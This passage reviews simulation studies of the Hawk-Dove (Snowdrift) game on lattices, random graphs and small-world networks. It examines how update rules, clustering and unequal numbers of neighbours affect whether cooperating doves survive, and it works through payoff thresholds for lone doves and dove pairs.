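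Although nothing in this reasoning is specific to proportional updating, Roca and colleagues found that timing made very little difference under the replicator rule, probably because players change strategy much less often under that rule. Suppose a dove has four dove and four hawk neighbours and all nine players earn about the same. Under proportional updating, it becomes a hawk about four times in nine. Under the replicator rule it almost never does, because its neighbours have no payoff advantage. A dove that has just been copied is therefore far more likely to switch in the same step under proportional updating.

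### Unconditional imitation

With synchronous updating, structure clearly favoured doves under only one of the three rules, unconditional imitation. Killingback and Doebeli had found the same on the lattice. According to Tomassini and colleagues, Hauert and Doebeli also reported this result in the supplementary material to their 2004 paper.

The share of doves changed in jumps as r increased. Under this rule, a player's choice depends only on who earns the most, not on how much more they earn. On the lattice, a hawk with h dove neighbours earns h(1 + r)/8, and a dove with d dove neighbours earns (8 − (8 − d)r)/8. The two are equal when r = (8 − h)/(8 + h − d). Changing r without crossing one of these values leaves every comparison unchanged, so the outcome stays the same. The thresholds of 3/5 and 5/6 for growing blocks of hawks and advancing borders of doves are two such values.

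Tomassini and colleagues also followed the first 100 time steps at r = 0.7 on the lattice, the random graph and the small-world network with p = 0.05. Under the replicator rule and proportional updating, the average share of doves fell steadily from 50% and then levelled off. Under unconditional imitation, it dropped suddenly, rose again and then fluctuated less and less. The drop was much larger with synchronous updating. It was also deeper on the lattice and the small-world network than on the random graph, where the later fluctuations were larger. Doves didn't die out in any run.

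The payoffs on the lattice explain the sudden drop. At r = 0.7, a hawk with five doves among its eight neighbours earns 5 × 1.7/8 = 1.06 per game, and no dove can earn more than 1. When half the players are doves, about 36% of hawks have at least five dove neighbours. Most players therefore have such a hawk in their neighbourhood and copy a hawk in the first step. The new hawks mostly meet other hawks and earn little. The remaining doves can then advance wherever they form a straight border, because r is below 5/6.

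### How far clustering protected doves

These simulations support the claim that clustering protects doves for unconditional imitation with synchronous updating, and for proportional updating at low r. At high r, they contradict it for both proportional updating and the replicator rule. Under proportional updating, structure added doves where they were already the majority and removed them where they were a minority. Under the replicator rule, the clustered networks lost all their doves at values of r where the random graph kept some.

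Tomassini and colleagues conclude that, compared with a mixed population, network structure can favour or inhibit cooperation, depending on the update rule, r and, to a lesser degree, timing. Isolating the effect of clustering requires a comparison with the random graph, because a mixed population lacks fixed neighbours as well as clustering. This matters most for unconditional imitation, where a share of cooperators above 1 − r could come partly from having a few fixed neighbours.

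The clustering coefficient is 0.43 on the lattice and about 0.31 at p = 0.1. The simulations also include no network between that value and the random graph's 0.003, so they can't show how much clustering has to fall before doves survive at high r, or whether the change is gradual.

### Triangles and unequal numbers of neighbours

Rewiring removes triangles and also gives players unequal numbers of neighbours, so a difference between the lattice and the random graph could come from either change. Tomassini and colleagues, however, write that their study allows them to unravel the role of clustering.

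The size of this second change follows from how they rewired the links. A player keeps each of its 8 original links with probability 1 − p and gains 8p new ones on average, so its number of neighbours has a variance of about 8p(1 − p) + 8p, or 8p(2 − p).

| Rewiring probability p | Clustering coefficient | Standard deviation of the number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lattice) | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.4 |
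| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 1 (random graph) | 0.003 | 2.8 |

At each step from the lattice to the random graph, clustering falls and the number of neighbours varies more between players, so none of the five networks has one change without the other. On the random graph, only about 14% of players have exactly 8 neighbours, and about 11% have 12 or more.

Unequal degrees (numbers of neighbours) can raise the share of doves without any change in clustering. Roca and colleagues used the replicator rule to compare three networks with an average of 8 neighbours per player: a random network where all degrees are equal, an ordinary random graph, and a scale-free network, in which a few players have very many neighbours. In the Snowdrift game, doves became clearly more common as degrees became more unequal.

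They explain that a player with many neighbours earns a lot whichever strategy it uses, so its neighbours tend to copy it. A well-connected hawk then earns less as its neighbours become hawks, while a well-connected dove earns even more as its neighbours become doves. Well-connected players therefore tend to become doves and spread that strategy to their neighbours.

This mechanism depends on adding up payoffs, but Tomassini and colleagues averaged them in the 2006 study. With averages, a player doesn't earn more just by having more neighbours. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci found in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* that switching from summed to average payoffs on scale-free networks reduced cooperation to about the level found on regular and random graphs. Since degrees are far more unequal on scale-free networks than on a random graph, the effect was probably much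 smaller in the 2006 study than in the simulations with summed payoffs.

Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, go further and describe the differences in degree on a random graph as small, but a standard deviation of 2.8 around an average of 8 is not negligible. Averaging payoffs also doesn't remove every effect of degree. At r = 0.8, a dove with one dove and seven hawk neighbours earns 0.3 per game, while one with one dove and three hawk neighbours earns 0.4, so a pair of doves with few other neighbours is better off than a pair on the lattice.

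Having few neighbours can also help hawks. Luthi and colleagues point out that with average payoffs, players are extremely vulnerable to a defector that has only one link. A hawk whose only neighbour is a dove averages 1 + r, the highest possible payoff. On a random graph of 2,500 players, only about seven have a single neighbour, but hawks with two or three neighbours have a weaker form of the same advantage. It isn't clear from these payoffs alone whether unequal degrees would help or harm doves overall.

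Unequal numbers of neighbours seem to have had little effect. Tomassini and colleagues noticed that their random-graph results under the replicator rule were close to Hauert and Doebeli's pair approximation, which leaves out triangles but gives every player the same number of neighbours. If unequal numbers had made a large difference, the two curves should have been further apart. The comparison is rough, because Tomassini and colleagues judged it from the plotted curves and Hauert and Doebeli used a different variant of the rule.

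Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) made the other comparison in *Social dilemmas, network reciprocity, and small-world property*. They simulated the Snowdrift game on small-world networks built from a ring and on random networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours. Each player compares itself with one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises smoothly with the neighbour's payoff minus its own, so it sometimes copies a neighbour who earns less. With an average of 4 neighbours, the fully rewired ring gave much the same pattern as the random network, even though the ring's players had unequal numbers of neighbours.

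The rewiring moves only one end of each link, however, so degrees vary less than on a true random graph. The number of neighbours also mattered. With 4 neighbours, doves died out on the unrewired ring at some payoffs in the Snowdrift range. With 16 neighbours, doves survived throughout that range even though the ring was more clustered, so high clustering alone was not enough to eliminate them under this rule.

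Neither comparison varies only the degrees within the 2006 model. Separating the two causes in that model would require a random graph in which every player has exactly 8 neighbours, as Roca and colleagues used in their own simulations three years later.

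## How shared neighbours decide whether a pair of doves survives

Tomassini and colleagues also worked out by hand why doves died out near r = 0.8 on the lattice but not on the random graph. They assumed that every player has the same number of neighbours, so any difference between the networks comes from triangles rather than unequal degrees.

In a mixed population with r = 0.8, 20% of players are doves, so a player and its eight neighbours include about two doves. Hauert and Doebeli had also found that doves on a lattice break up into many small, isolated groups. Tomassini and colleagues therefore asked what happens to one dove, or two linked doves, surrounded by hawks.

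The payoffs below are averages per game in the Snowdrift form (R = 1, S = 1 − r, T = 1 + r and P = 0).

### A lone dove among hawks

A lone dove meets only hawks and earns 1 − r. Each hawk next to it has one dove and seven hawks as neighbours, so it earns (1 + r)/8. The dove earns more when r is below 7/9, or about 0.778. At r = 0.7, the dove earns 0.3 and each hawk beside it earns about 0.21, but at r = 0.8, the dove earns 0.2 and each hawk earns 0.225.

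Under the replicator rule, players never copy a neighbour that earns less, so this comparison determines what happens to the dove. Below 7/9, it stays a dove and its neighbours sometimes copy it. Above 7/9, they never copy it, and it eventually copies one of them. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, made the same calculation and confirmed 7/9 by simulating doves invading a lattice of hawks.

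When every player has k neighbours, the threshold for a lone dove is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 3/5 with 4 neighbours and 5/7 with 6. Clustering doesn't affect it, because each hawk around a lone dove has exactly one dove neighbour, whether or not the hawks are linked to one another. The threshold is therefore the same on a lattice as on a random network with the same k, so it can't explain why their results differ.

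### Two linked doves

Clustering starts to matter with two doves, because a hawk can then neighbour both. The payoffs on the 8-neighbour lattice are as follows.

| Player | Dove neighbours | Average payoff | At r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either dove in the pair | 1 | (1 + 7(1 − r))/8 = (8 − 7r)/8 | 0.300 |
| Hawk next to one of the doves | 1 | (1 + r)/8 | 0.225 |
| Hawk next to both doves | 2 | 2(1 + r)/8 | 0.450 |

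A hawk next to both doves earns 2 + 2r, which is more than the 8 − 7r each dove earns when r is above 2/3. A hawk next to only one of them earns 1 + r, which is less than 8 − 7r when r is below 7/8. So when r is between 2/3 and 7/8, a dove in the pair can become a hawk if the two doves share a hawk neighbour, and hawks next to only one of the doves can become doves.

How often each happens depends on how many neighbours the doves share. Two doves side by side on the lattice share four neighbours, two above them and two below, while two that touch at a corner share only two. Each player has four neighbours of each kind, so a pair shares three on average. In general, the average is Γ(k − 1), which here is 3/7 × 7 = 3. Each dove therefore also has an average of four hawk neighbours that the other dove doesn't.

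With asynchronous updating, the chance that a given dove brings in a new member in one update is the product of three factors:

- The update falls on one of the dove's own four hawks, with probability 4/N in a population of N players.
- That hawk compares itself with the dove, with probability 1/8.
- It copies the dove, with probability (7 − 8r)/(8(1 + r)). This is the difference in their payoffs divided by 1 + r, the largest difference possible.

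The chance that the dove itself becomes a hawk has the same form. The dove is chosen to update with probability 1/N, picks one of the three shared hawks with probability 3/8, and copies that hawk with probability (9r − 6)/(8(1 + r)). Cancelling the common factors leaves 4(7 − 8r) for a gain and 3(9r − 6) for a loss. These are equal at r = 46/59, or about 0.780, and above this value the pair is more likely to lose a member than to gain one.

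At r = 0.8, the two quantities are 2.4 and 3.6, so the pair gains a member before it loses one in 40% of cases. In the other 60%, a lone dove remains. Since r is above 7/9, this dove can't convert any hawks and eventually becomes a hawk too.

On a random graph of 2,500 players, two linked doves share only about 0.02 neighbours on average. Almost every neighbouring hawk is linked to only one dove and earns less than either of them, so the pair is safe up to r = 7/8. When r is between 7/9 and 7/8, a lone dove on such a network disappears but a pair can survive. On the lattice, this range is only 0.778 to 0.780, so a second dove adds almost no protection.

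With synchronous updating, several hawks can copy the same dove in one step. Tomassini and colleagues therefore compare the chance that at least one of the four hawks copies the dove with the chance that the dove becomes a hawk. They find that losses are more likely when r is above about 0.775. Their printed inequality omits a factor of 1/8 that comes from averaging the payoffs, and restoring it raises the threshold to about 0.779. The factor cancels out of the asynchronous calculation, so it doesn't affect the 46/59 result.

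When r is below 2/3, even a hawk next to both doves earns less than either dove, so the pair can't lose a member on either network. Shared neighbours then only slow the pair's growth. At r = 0.5, the same payoffs imply that a pair on the lattice gains members about a fifth less often than a pair with no shared neighbours.

Shared neighbours harm doves because an extra dove nearby raises a hawk's payoff more than a dove's. If one of a hawk's neighbours changes from hawk to dove, the hawk's payoff rises by 1 + r. The same change raises a dove's payoff by only r, because the dove was already earning 1 − r from that neighbour.

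Roca and colleagues make a similar argument for larger groups. They write that when doves gather, the payoffs of the surrounding hawks rise more than those of the doves, and the group breaks up before it can grow. They argue that clustering makes this worse by letting players in the same area all have many dove neighbours at once. The explanation fits the loss of doves at medium and high r, but not the small gain at very low r.

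### The threshold for other amounts of clustering

Tomassini and colleagues give thresholds only for the lattice and the random graph, but their expressions also yield a general formula. With k neighbours and clustering coefficient Γ, each dove has (1 − Γ)(k − 1) hawk neighbours of its own and shares Γ(k − 1) with the other dove. Gains and losses are equal when

(1 − Γ) × [(k − 1) − kr] = Γ × [(k + 1)r − (k − 2)]

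The solution is r = (k − 1 − Γ)/(k + Γ). With k = 8, r is 46/59 when Γ is 3/7 and 7/8 when Γ is 0. The values of Γ below for the small-world networks come from Barrat and Weigt's formula.

| Rewiring probability p | Clustering coefficient Γ | Value of r above which a pair is more likely to lose a member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lattice) | 0.43 | 0.780 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.793 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.805 |
| 1 (random graph) | 0.003 | 0.874 |

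At p = 0.1, losing a quarter of the triangles raises the threshold by only 0.025. This fits the simulations, where doves died out at about the same r on the lattice and the small-world networks.

The formula also predicts the threshold for networks between p = 0.1 and p = 1, which were not simulated. The threshold should rise by about 0.02 for every 0.1 fall in clustering. Rewiring a fifth of the links would bring it to about 0.825, roughly halfway between its values on the lattice and the random graph.

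If Γ is above (k − 1)/(2k), which is 7/16 for k = 8, a pair's threshold is lower than a lone dove's. The lattice's Γ of 3/7 is just under this limit, so its two thresholds are close. The same is true of the 6-neighbour lattice, where Γ is 0.4, the limit is 5/12, and the thresholds are 0.714 for a lone dove and 0.719 for a pair. Without triangles, the threshold for a pair with six neighbours each would be 5/6.

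### A pair of hawks at low r

At very low r, hawks are the rare strategy, and the same method shows why they are rarer than in a mixed population. A lone hawk soon becomes a pair, but below r = 1/9 both hawks earn less than every dove around them, even a dove next to both.

If no dove is next to both hawks, the limit rises to 1/8. Each hawk then only has to earn less than a dove next to one hawk, so the condition is 7(1 + r)/8 < (8 − r)/8. At r = 0.1, each hawk earns 0.9625, a dove next to both hawks earns 0.975 and a dove next to one hawk earns 0.9875, so the hawks can turn back into doves and no dove copies them. In a mixed population at this ratio, 10% of players would be hawks.

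Triangles make little difference to a pair of hawks. Between 1/9 and 1/8, doves next to both hawks can copy them, while the hawks can copy doves that are next to only one of them. Balancing these two processes, as for the doves, gives a threshold of 1/(k + Γ), which is 0.119 on the lattice and 0.125 without triangles. Clustering therefore lowers the threshold by about 0.006, compared with about 0.095 for a pair of doves. The effect for doves is 2k − 1 times as large, or 15 times with 8 neighbours.

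This suggests that the doves' gain at very low r comes from having few, fixed neighbours. When a hawk has only eight neighbours, it plays an eighth of its games against the neighbour that copied it, and it loses more in those games than it gains by playing hawk in the rest. With more neighbours, the loss would matter less, and the range of r in which hawk pairs shrink would narrow towards zero. Triangles slightly reduce the doves' gain, because the doves next to both hawks earn the least and are the first to copy them.

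### What the calculation leaves out

The lattice threshold of 46/59 uses an average of three shared neighbours. On the 8-neighbour lattice, side-by-side pairs share four neighbours and diagonal pairs share two, so the two kinds of pair have different thresholds.

| Arrangement of the two doves | Shared neighbours | Threshold | Chance of gaining a member before losing one at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
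| Side by side | 4 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 27% |
| Touching at a corner | 2 | 47/58 = 0.810 | 56% |

Side-by-side pairs start to lose doves more often than they gain them at values of r where a lone dove is still safe. With asynchronous updating, a pair that loses one dove can still recover for r up to 7/9, because the remaining dove earns more than its neighbours and one of them can switch to playing dove. Pairs that touch at a corner do better than the average suggests, and by this calculation alone some of them could grow at r = 0.8.

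That growth is unlikely to last, because a third dove puts the group at greater risk. It can join either dove of a corner pair in five places, and in four of them a hawk then has all three doves as neighbours. At r = 0.8, that hawk earns 3 × 1.8/8 = 0.675, while the best-placed dove, with two dove neighbours, earns 0.4.

On a random graph, a third dove usually has no such effect. The three doves form a chain, and each neighbouring hawk is still next to only one of them. The chain can keep growing until it meets other doves or closes a loop, which happens soon when players are about four steps apart on average.

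The argument is also limited by its assumption that no other doves are nearby. Tomassini and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption gives the pair its best chance of survival. At r = 0.8, a hawk next to one dove of the pair and one dove outside it earns 0.45, as much as if it were next to both doves of the pair. If 20% of players on a random graph were doves, scattered at random, about 79% of the hawks beside a pair would have at least one other dove as a neighbour, compared with about 13% if only 2% of players were doves.

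The calculation therefore tests whether doves can survive when they are rare, and doesn't predict their final share. This may also explain why only a small share of doves survived on the random graph. A pair is safe there while other doves are scarce, but as doves become more common, more of the neighbouring hawks earn enough for the pair to copy them.

The assumption of equal degrees is the furthest from the 2006 simulations, whose random graph gave players different numbers of neighbours. A hawk with n neighbours, one of them a dove, earns (1 + r)/n, so hawks with fewer neighbours earn more from a single dove. At r = 0.8, a hawk with five neighbours earns 0.36, more than the 0.3 earned by a dove in a pair with eight neighbours each. About one in ten of the hawks beside a pair has five neighbours or fewer, so roughly three in four pairs are next to at least one such hawk. Most pairs on this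 random graph are therefore at some risk even when r is well below 7/8.

At r = 0.8, a hawk with ten neighbours, only one of them a dove, earns 0.18. A lone dove earns 0.2, so the hawk may copy the dove. Tomassini and colleagues' claim that a dove surrounded by eight hawks is doomed above r = 7/9 "whatever the topology may be" holds only if each of those hawks has at most eight neighbours.

By a rough calculation, if the hawks around a pair have the range of degrees typical of a random graph and each dove has eight neighbours, the pair gains members about five times as often as it loses them at r = 0.8. On the lattice, it loses members 1.5 times as often as it gains them. Rare doves therefore still do better on the random graph than on the lattice when degrees are unequal, though the advantage is smaller than the original argument implies.

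Hauert used the growth of a 3-by-3 block as a rule of thumb for the fate of cooperators, but found it less useful when copying involves chance. Roca and colleagues go further and argue that no small set of arrangements decides the outcome under such rules. Their evidence comes from the Stag Hunt, where the final result under the replicator rule depends on the starting share of cooperators. This objection to reasoning from small groups is weaker in the Hawk-Dove game, because the starting share made little difference there and most of the doves left near extinction are alone or in pairs.

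A one-step argument also misses the effect of loops longer than triangles. On the 4-neighbour lattice, two linked doves never share a neighbour, so the formula gives them the same threshold, 3/4, as on a random network where everyone has 4 neighbours. But in four of the six places where a third dove can join, the three doves form a bend, and the hawk inside the bend is next to both end doves. This hawk earns more than the end doves whenever r is above 2/5. The hawk and the three doves form a loop of four. Such loops are rare on a random network, so doves should do slightly worse on the lattice, even though neither network has many triangles.

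The available simulations are consistent with this. When each player had 4 neighbours and used the replicator rule, Roca and colleagues found similar results on the lattice and the random network, with a slightly stronger effect on the lattice. Morita also attributes the lattices' unexpectedly high effective clustering to loops of four or more players. The pair argument may therefore understate how much the local pattern of links harms doves on the 8-neighbour lattice, which has both triangles and many longer loops.

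## The 2009 comparison that separated clustering from the number of neighbours

Unlike the lattice, the random graph in the 2006 study had almost no triangles, and its players had unequal numbers of neighbours. In a study posted in 2008 and published in 2009, Roca and colleagues removed the difference in neighbour numbers by comparing each lattice with random networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours as on the lattice.

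### A plane of games on matched networks

Their populations had 10,000 players with 4, 6 or 8 neighbours each. They used the two square lattices for 4 and 8 neighbours, and a triangular lattice, where Γ is 0.4, for 6. They compared each lattice with a matching random network and with a mixed population. Any difference between the random network and the mixed population comes from having a few fixed neighbours. Any further difference between the lattice and the random network comes from the spatial arrangement, which includes triangles when players have 6 or 8 neighbours but not when they have 4.

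They also simulated many games besides Hawk-Dove. They kept R at 1 and P at 0 and varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, giving a grid of 41 by 41 games. One of the grid's four squares is the Harmony game, where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

| Square | S | T | Result in a mixed population | Average share of cooperators, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
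| Harmony | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | All cooperate | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Both strategies coexist | 0.5 |
| Stag Hunt | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | All cooperate or all defect | 0.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 | All defect | 0 |

The Hawk-Dove game is the diagonal of the Snowdrift square where T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, and 21 of the simulated games lie on it. Anywhere in the square, the share of cooperators in a mixed population settles at S/(S + T − 1), which equals 1 − r on the diagonal.

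Roca and colleagues summarised each square by its average final share of cooperators. For a mixed population, the average over the Snowdrift square is exactly 0.5, because every game with a share of x is matched by one with a share of 1 − x. The average can stay the same even when the results change, because a gain in doves at low r cancels an equal loss at high r.

Each run started with half the players cooperating and lasted 10,000 time steps. The final share of cooperators was the average over the last 1,000 steps. With 100 runs per game, each combination of network and rule took 168,100 runs.

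The four imitation rules were the replicator rule, the variant in which all neighbours compete at once, proportional updating and unconditional imitation. The study also used the Fermi rule to vary how strongly payoffs influence copying. Under this rule, a player picks a random neighbour and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own. When β is large, players almost always copy a neighbour who earns more and almost never one who earns less. When β is close to zero, the probability of copying is close to 1/2 whatever the payoffs.

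### Fewer doves under the replicator rule

Under the replicator rule, the random networks slightly lowered cooperation in the Snowdrift square. The effect weakened as the number of neighbours rose from 4 to 8, as expected if it arose because players met too few others to sample the population fairly. A few fixed neighbours are therefore enough to make doves somewhat rarer, even without triangles.

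Cooperation levels on the lattice and the random network were nearly the same with 4 neighbours, but differed with 6 and 8. With these larger neighbourhoods, cooperators in the Snowdrift square were rarer on the lattice, especially at low S, which corresponds to high r on the Hawk-Dove diagonal. In 2006, doves had also died out on the lattice at high r, while a few survived on the random graph. Since all players in the 2009 comparison had the same number of neighbours, unequal degrees can't explain why cooperators were rarer on the lattice.

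Triangles are the most likely cause of the difference at 6 and 8 neighbours, because the 4-neighbour lattice, which has many loops of four but no triangles, behaved much like the random network. This evidence is indirect, because the 8-neighbour lattice has more long loops than the 4-neighbour lattice, as well as more triangles.

Roca and colleagues describe the loss of cooperation in the Snowdrift square as fairly small. Clustering had a much larger effect on the Stag Hunt, where it increased cooperation. Cooperators took over in many games that defectors would have won in a mixed population. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony squares hardly changed.

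The variant in which all neighbours compete gave slightly stronger effects. Proportional updating gave much weaker effects, mainly in the Stag Hunt. Tomassini and colleagues found that structure added doves at low r and removed them at high r under proportional updating. The two results are compatible because such changes would partly cancel in the average. Under the Fermi rule, the 8-neighbour lattice gave results close to those of the replicator rule when β was 10, and the lattice's effect shrank as β fell to 1 and then to 0.1.

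### More doves under unconditional imitation

Under unconditional imitation, the random networks had a marked effect of their own. In their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues report that this effect grew with the number of neighbours in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift squares, whereas under the replicator rule it shrank as the number of neighbours rose. Some of the departure from 1 − r that Killingback and Doebeli found on the lattice may therefore come from fixed neighbours rather than clustering.

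The difference between lattices and random networks again depended on triangles. With 4 neighbours, the boundaries between outcomes fell at the same values of S and T on both. With 6 and 8 neighbours, the lattices had far more cooperation. Nearly everyone cooperated in the Stag Hunt, and cooperation also rose clearly in the Snowdrift and Prisoner's Dilemma squares, more than in any other set-up in the study.

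According to Roca and colleagues, unconditional imitation gives different results from the replicator rule because it is deterministic. Under unconditional imitation, a straight border between cooperators and defectors advances as a whole, so the payoffs along it largely determine the outcome. This sets the limit for doves at r = 5/6 on the 8-neighbour lattice.

On the triangular lattice, a cooperator on a straight border has four cooperating neighbours and two defecting ones, so it earns 4 + 2S. The defector facing it earns 2T. Cooperators therefore advance when T − S is below 2, which is true for every r below 1 in the Hawk-Dove game.

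Lone hawks also do less damage there. With synchronous updating, a lone hawk among doves earns 6 + 6r and converts its six neighbours. Each new hawk then has three dove neighbours and earns 3 + 3r, while doves further out earn 6. The doves next to the hawks copy the doves further out, so the hawks never spread beyond the group of seven. On the 8-neighbour lattice, a block of nine hawks starts to grow once r is above 3/5.

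### Short distances without the loss of triangles

To test whether the distance between players matters, Roca and colleagues reshuffled about 1% of the lattice's links. Unlike Tomassini and colleagues, they kept every player's number of neighbours unchanged. The resulting small-world network keeps roughly 97% of the lattice's triangles but has far shorter routes.

With 8 neighbours, the results were almost identical to those on the lattice under all four imitation rules. The main difference was speed. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation spread along the new links to distant parts of the network, so the population reached full cooperation sooner.

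Short distances therefore made little difference to the final share of cooperators. Like the 2006 study, the test does not show how much clustering a network must lose before its results approach those of a random network.

### How the update rule settles the Hawk-Dove dispute

Killingback and Doebeli had found that the 8-neighbour lattice helps doves, while Hauert and Doebeli had found that it usually harms them. Roca and colleagues simulated both models with the same lattice, starting share of doves and running time, so that only the update rule differed.

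Under both rules, doves were more common than in a mixed population at low T and rarer at high T. The change came at a T of about 1.7 (r = 0.7) under unconditional imitation and about 1.15 (r = 0.15) under the replicator rule. Between these two values, the same game on the same lattice has more doves than a mixed population under unconditional imitation and fewer under the replicator rule. Both earlier findings were correct for the rule each study had used.

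Hauert and Doebeli had used the variant in which all neighbours compete, but that variant changed the results only slightly. The two crossing points come from comparing the lattice with a mixed population, so they include the effect of having eight fixed neighbours as well as the effect of clustering.

The same explanation accounts for why a lattice helped cooperators in Nowak and May's Prisoner's Dilemma but mostly didn't in Hauert and Doebeli's Snowdrift game. Nowak and May had used unconditional imitation. When Roca and colleagues used the same rule for both games, the lattice's effect depended on T in a similar way in each, with no sudden change at the boundary between them.

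### Whether cooperation needs clustering at all

A second disagreement concerned clustering in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod (2001), in *The Role of Social Structure in the Maintenance of Cooperative Regimes*, asked whether cooperation survives on a lattice because players keep the same partners or because their neighbourhoods overlap.

They simulated 256 players playing four-move games, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player's strategy consisted of its chances of cooperating on the first move, after the other player cooperated, and after the other player defected. After each period, each player copied the most successful player it had met if that player had earned more, with occasional mistakes in copying.

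| Partners | Average payoff per move |
|---|---|
| New random partners every period | 1.09 |
| Four neighbours on a lattice | 2.56 |
| Four random partners, kept throughout | 2.58 |
| Random partners, kept throughout, in unequal numbers | 2.48 |
| The same, but each partner replaced for one period with probability 0.3 | 2.10 |
| The same, with probability 0.5 | 1.26 |

Cooperation persisted as well among permanent, randomly chosen partners as on a lattice, but it collapsed when partners changed too often. Cohen and colleagues concluded that lasting partnerships are enough to sustain cooperation. They did not rule out that clustering also contributes, and they mentioned small positive effects from it in other experiments.

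In 2004, Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli came to a different view in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their players chose how much to invest in helping others, which reduced their own payoff, and copied the investment of their most successful neighbour. The simulations compared random networks with model social networks, in which people meet through shared acquaintances and so form many triangles. Cooperation disappeared when the average number of neighbours reached about 20 on the random networks and about 150 on the social ones. Ifti and colleagues took this as strong evidence that clustering is what establishes and maintains cooperation.

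Roca and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different numbers of neighbours on the two studies' lattices. Each player on Cohen and colleagues' lattice had 4 neighbours, so the lattice had no triangles and could not have shown their effect. Cohen and colleagues used "clustering" to mean a different property, the overlap between players' neighbourhoods. On their lattice, two diagonally adjacent players are not linked but share two neighbours, and the four players form a loop.

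This explains the 2001 result well. It fits the 2004 study less well, because that study's main evidence came from the social networks, not from a lattice with 8 neighbours. The number of neighbours also varies more on those social networks than on random graphs, so clustering was not the only difference between them.

Ifti and colleagues' lattice results avoid that problem, because every player on the lattice has the same number of neighbours. Players still invested substantially with 80 neighbours each, and investment fell almost to zero only with 120. A lattice that links each player to the 120 nearest others has a Γ of about 0.55. So this lattice, like the social networks, sustained cooperation with several times as many neighbours as the random networks could.

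The two findings are compatible, because lasting partnerships can sustain cooperation when players have few neighbours, and triangles can help when players have more. But both studies used versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players copied the most successful individual they knew, so neither result implies that clustering helps doves under the replicator rule.

### Hauert's survey and its short runs

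In their review, Roca and colleagues also say their findings refute Hauert, who they say held that the effect of lattices hardly depends on the update rule. Hauert's claim was narrower. He wrote that his conclusions seemed "almost independent of the update rule of the lattice", meaning whether players update together or one at a time. He found that how players choose strategies mattered far more.

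The objection to Hauert's short runs is stronger. He had stopped early to keep the lattice's limited size from affecting the results. Roca and colleagues reply that the only way to check for such effects is to simulate larger lattices, and that stopping early merely adds an error of unknown size. In the Stag Hunt, for instance, groups of cooperators can take a long time to fill the lattice.

His grid of games was also coarser, with steps of 0.2, so only six of its games lie on the Hawk-Dove diagonal, compared with 21 in the later study.

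The two studies disagree about the Stag Hunt when copying involves chance. Hauert found that a lattice helped cooperators when they started out rare and harmed them when they started out common. Roca and colleagues found that it helped at every starting proportion of cooperators they tried. But their proportions ranged from one third to two thirds, while Hauert's were 20% and 80%, so run length may not fully explain the disagreement.

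### The local-density explanation

Roca and colleagues use the share of cooperators in a player's own neighbourhood, which they call the local density, to explain why triangles help cooperators in the Stag Hunt but harm them in the Hawk-Dove game.

1. On a network, a player's payoff depends on the share of cooperators among its neighbours, x̂, and not on their share in the whole population, x. With k neighbours, a cooperator earns k[x̂ + (1 − x̂)S] and a defector earns kx̂T.
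2. A cooperator and a defector with the same local share earn equal payoffs when x̂ = S/(S + T − 1). In the Hawk-Dove game, this balance point is 1 − r.
3. Copying produces groups of cooperators, where x̂ is higher than x. Triangles strengthen the effect, because a new cooperator is linked to the player it copied and probably also to some of that player's cooperating neighbours.
4. In the Stag Hunt, cooperators earn more than defectors when the local share is above the balance point, so a group that passes it keeps growing. In the Hawk-Dove game, hawks earn more above the balance point, so players turn to hawk until the local share is back at 1 − r. If the share in the whole population is lower than the local share, it ends up below 1 − r.

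One of their Stag Hunt examples has S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, which puts the balance point at 65% cooperators. A mixed population that starts with 50% cooperators ends up with only defectors. On the 8-neighbour lattice, a cooperator earns more than a defector with the same surroundings if at least six of its eight neighbours cooperate. When half the players start as cooperators at random, about 14% of players have that many. In the simulation, isolated cooperators disappear at first, but groups in favourable places survive and eventually fill the lattice.

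The argument also suggests why the effect on the Hawk-Dove game is smaller. In the Stag Hunt, each increase in cooperation leads to another until everyone cooperates. In the Hawk-Dove game, groups of doves start to break up soon after they form, so they never affect the population as much.

When everyone has k neighbours, each dove belongs to exactly k neighbourhoods, so the average of the local share x̂ over all players equals x. Groups can therefore raise the local share above x for some players only if it is below x for others. Where doves form groups, the local share is higher for doves than for hawks, and that difference on its own helps doves.

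Suppose r = 0.5 and 61% of players are doves. If doves make up 65% of a dove's neighbours and 55% of a hawk's, both strategies earn about 0.825 per game. By this calculation, grouping would raise the equilibrium share of doves from 50% to 61%, the opposite of what the simulations show.

The explanation therefore works only if players copy others with similar surroundings, which is plausible where linked players share neighbours. At r = 0.5, a dove with five dove neighbours out of eight earns 0.81 per game, and a hawk in the same position earns 0.94. With three dove neighbours, the dove earns 0.69 and the hawk 0.56. Copying then pushes the local share of doves towards one half wherever doves and hawks meet.

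The overall share of doves can still be lower if some hawks have no doves nearby. If 20% of players are hawks with no dove neighbours and the local share for the rest averages one half, doves make up 40% of the population. Doves with only dove neighbours would have the opposite effect. By this argument, then, doves should lose share only when enough hawks have no doves nearby, which is more likely at high r. The review's version of the argument is closer to this, as it refers to the local shares at the edges of groups. Researchers measured the groups themselves in 2010.

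### Best response and the loss of network effects

All the rules in the main comparison involve copying. In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, the same three researchers repeated the comparison using best response instead. They used lattices, small-world networks, both kinds of random network and two kinds of scale-free network. Together these cover high and low clustering, and both equal and very unequal numbers of neighbours.

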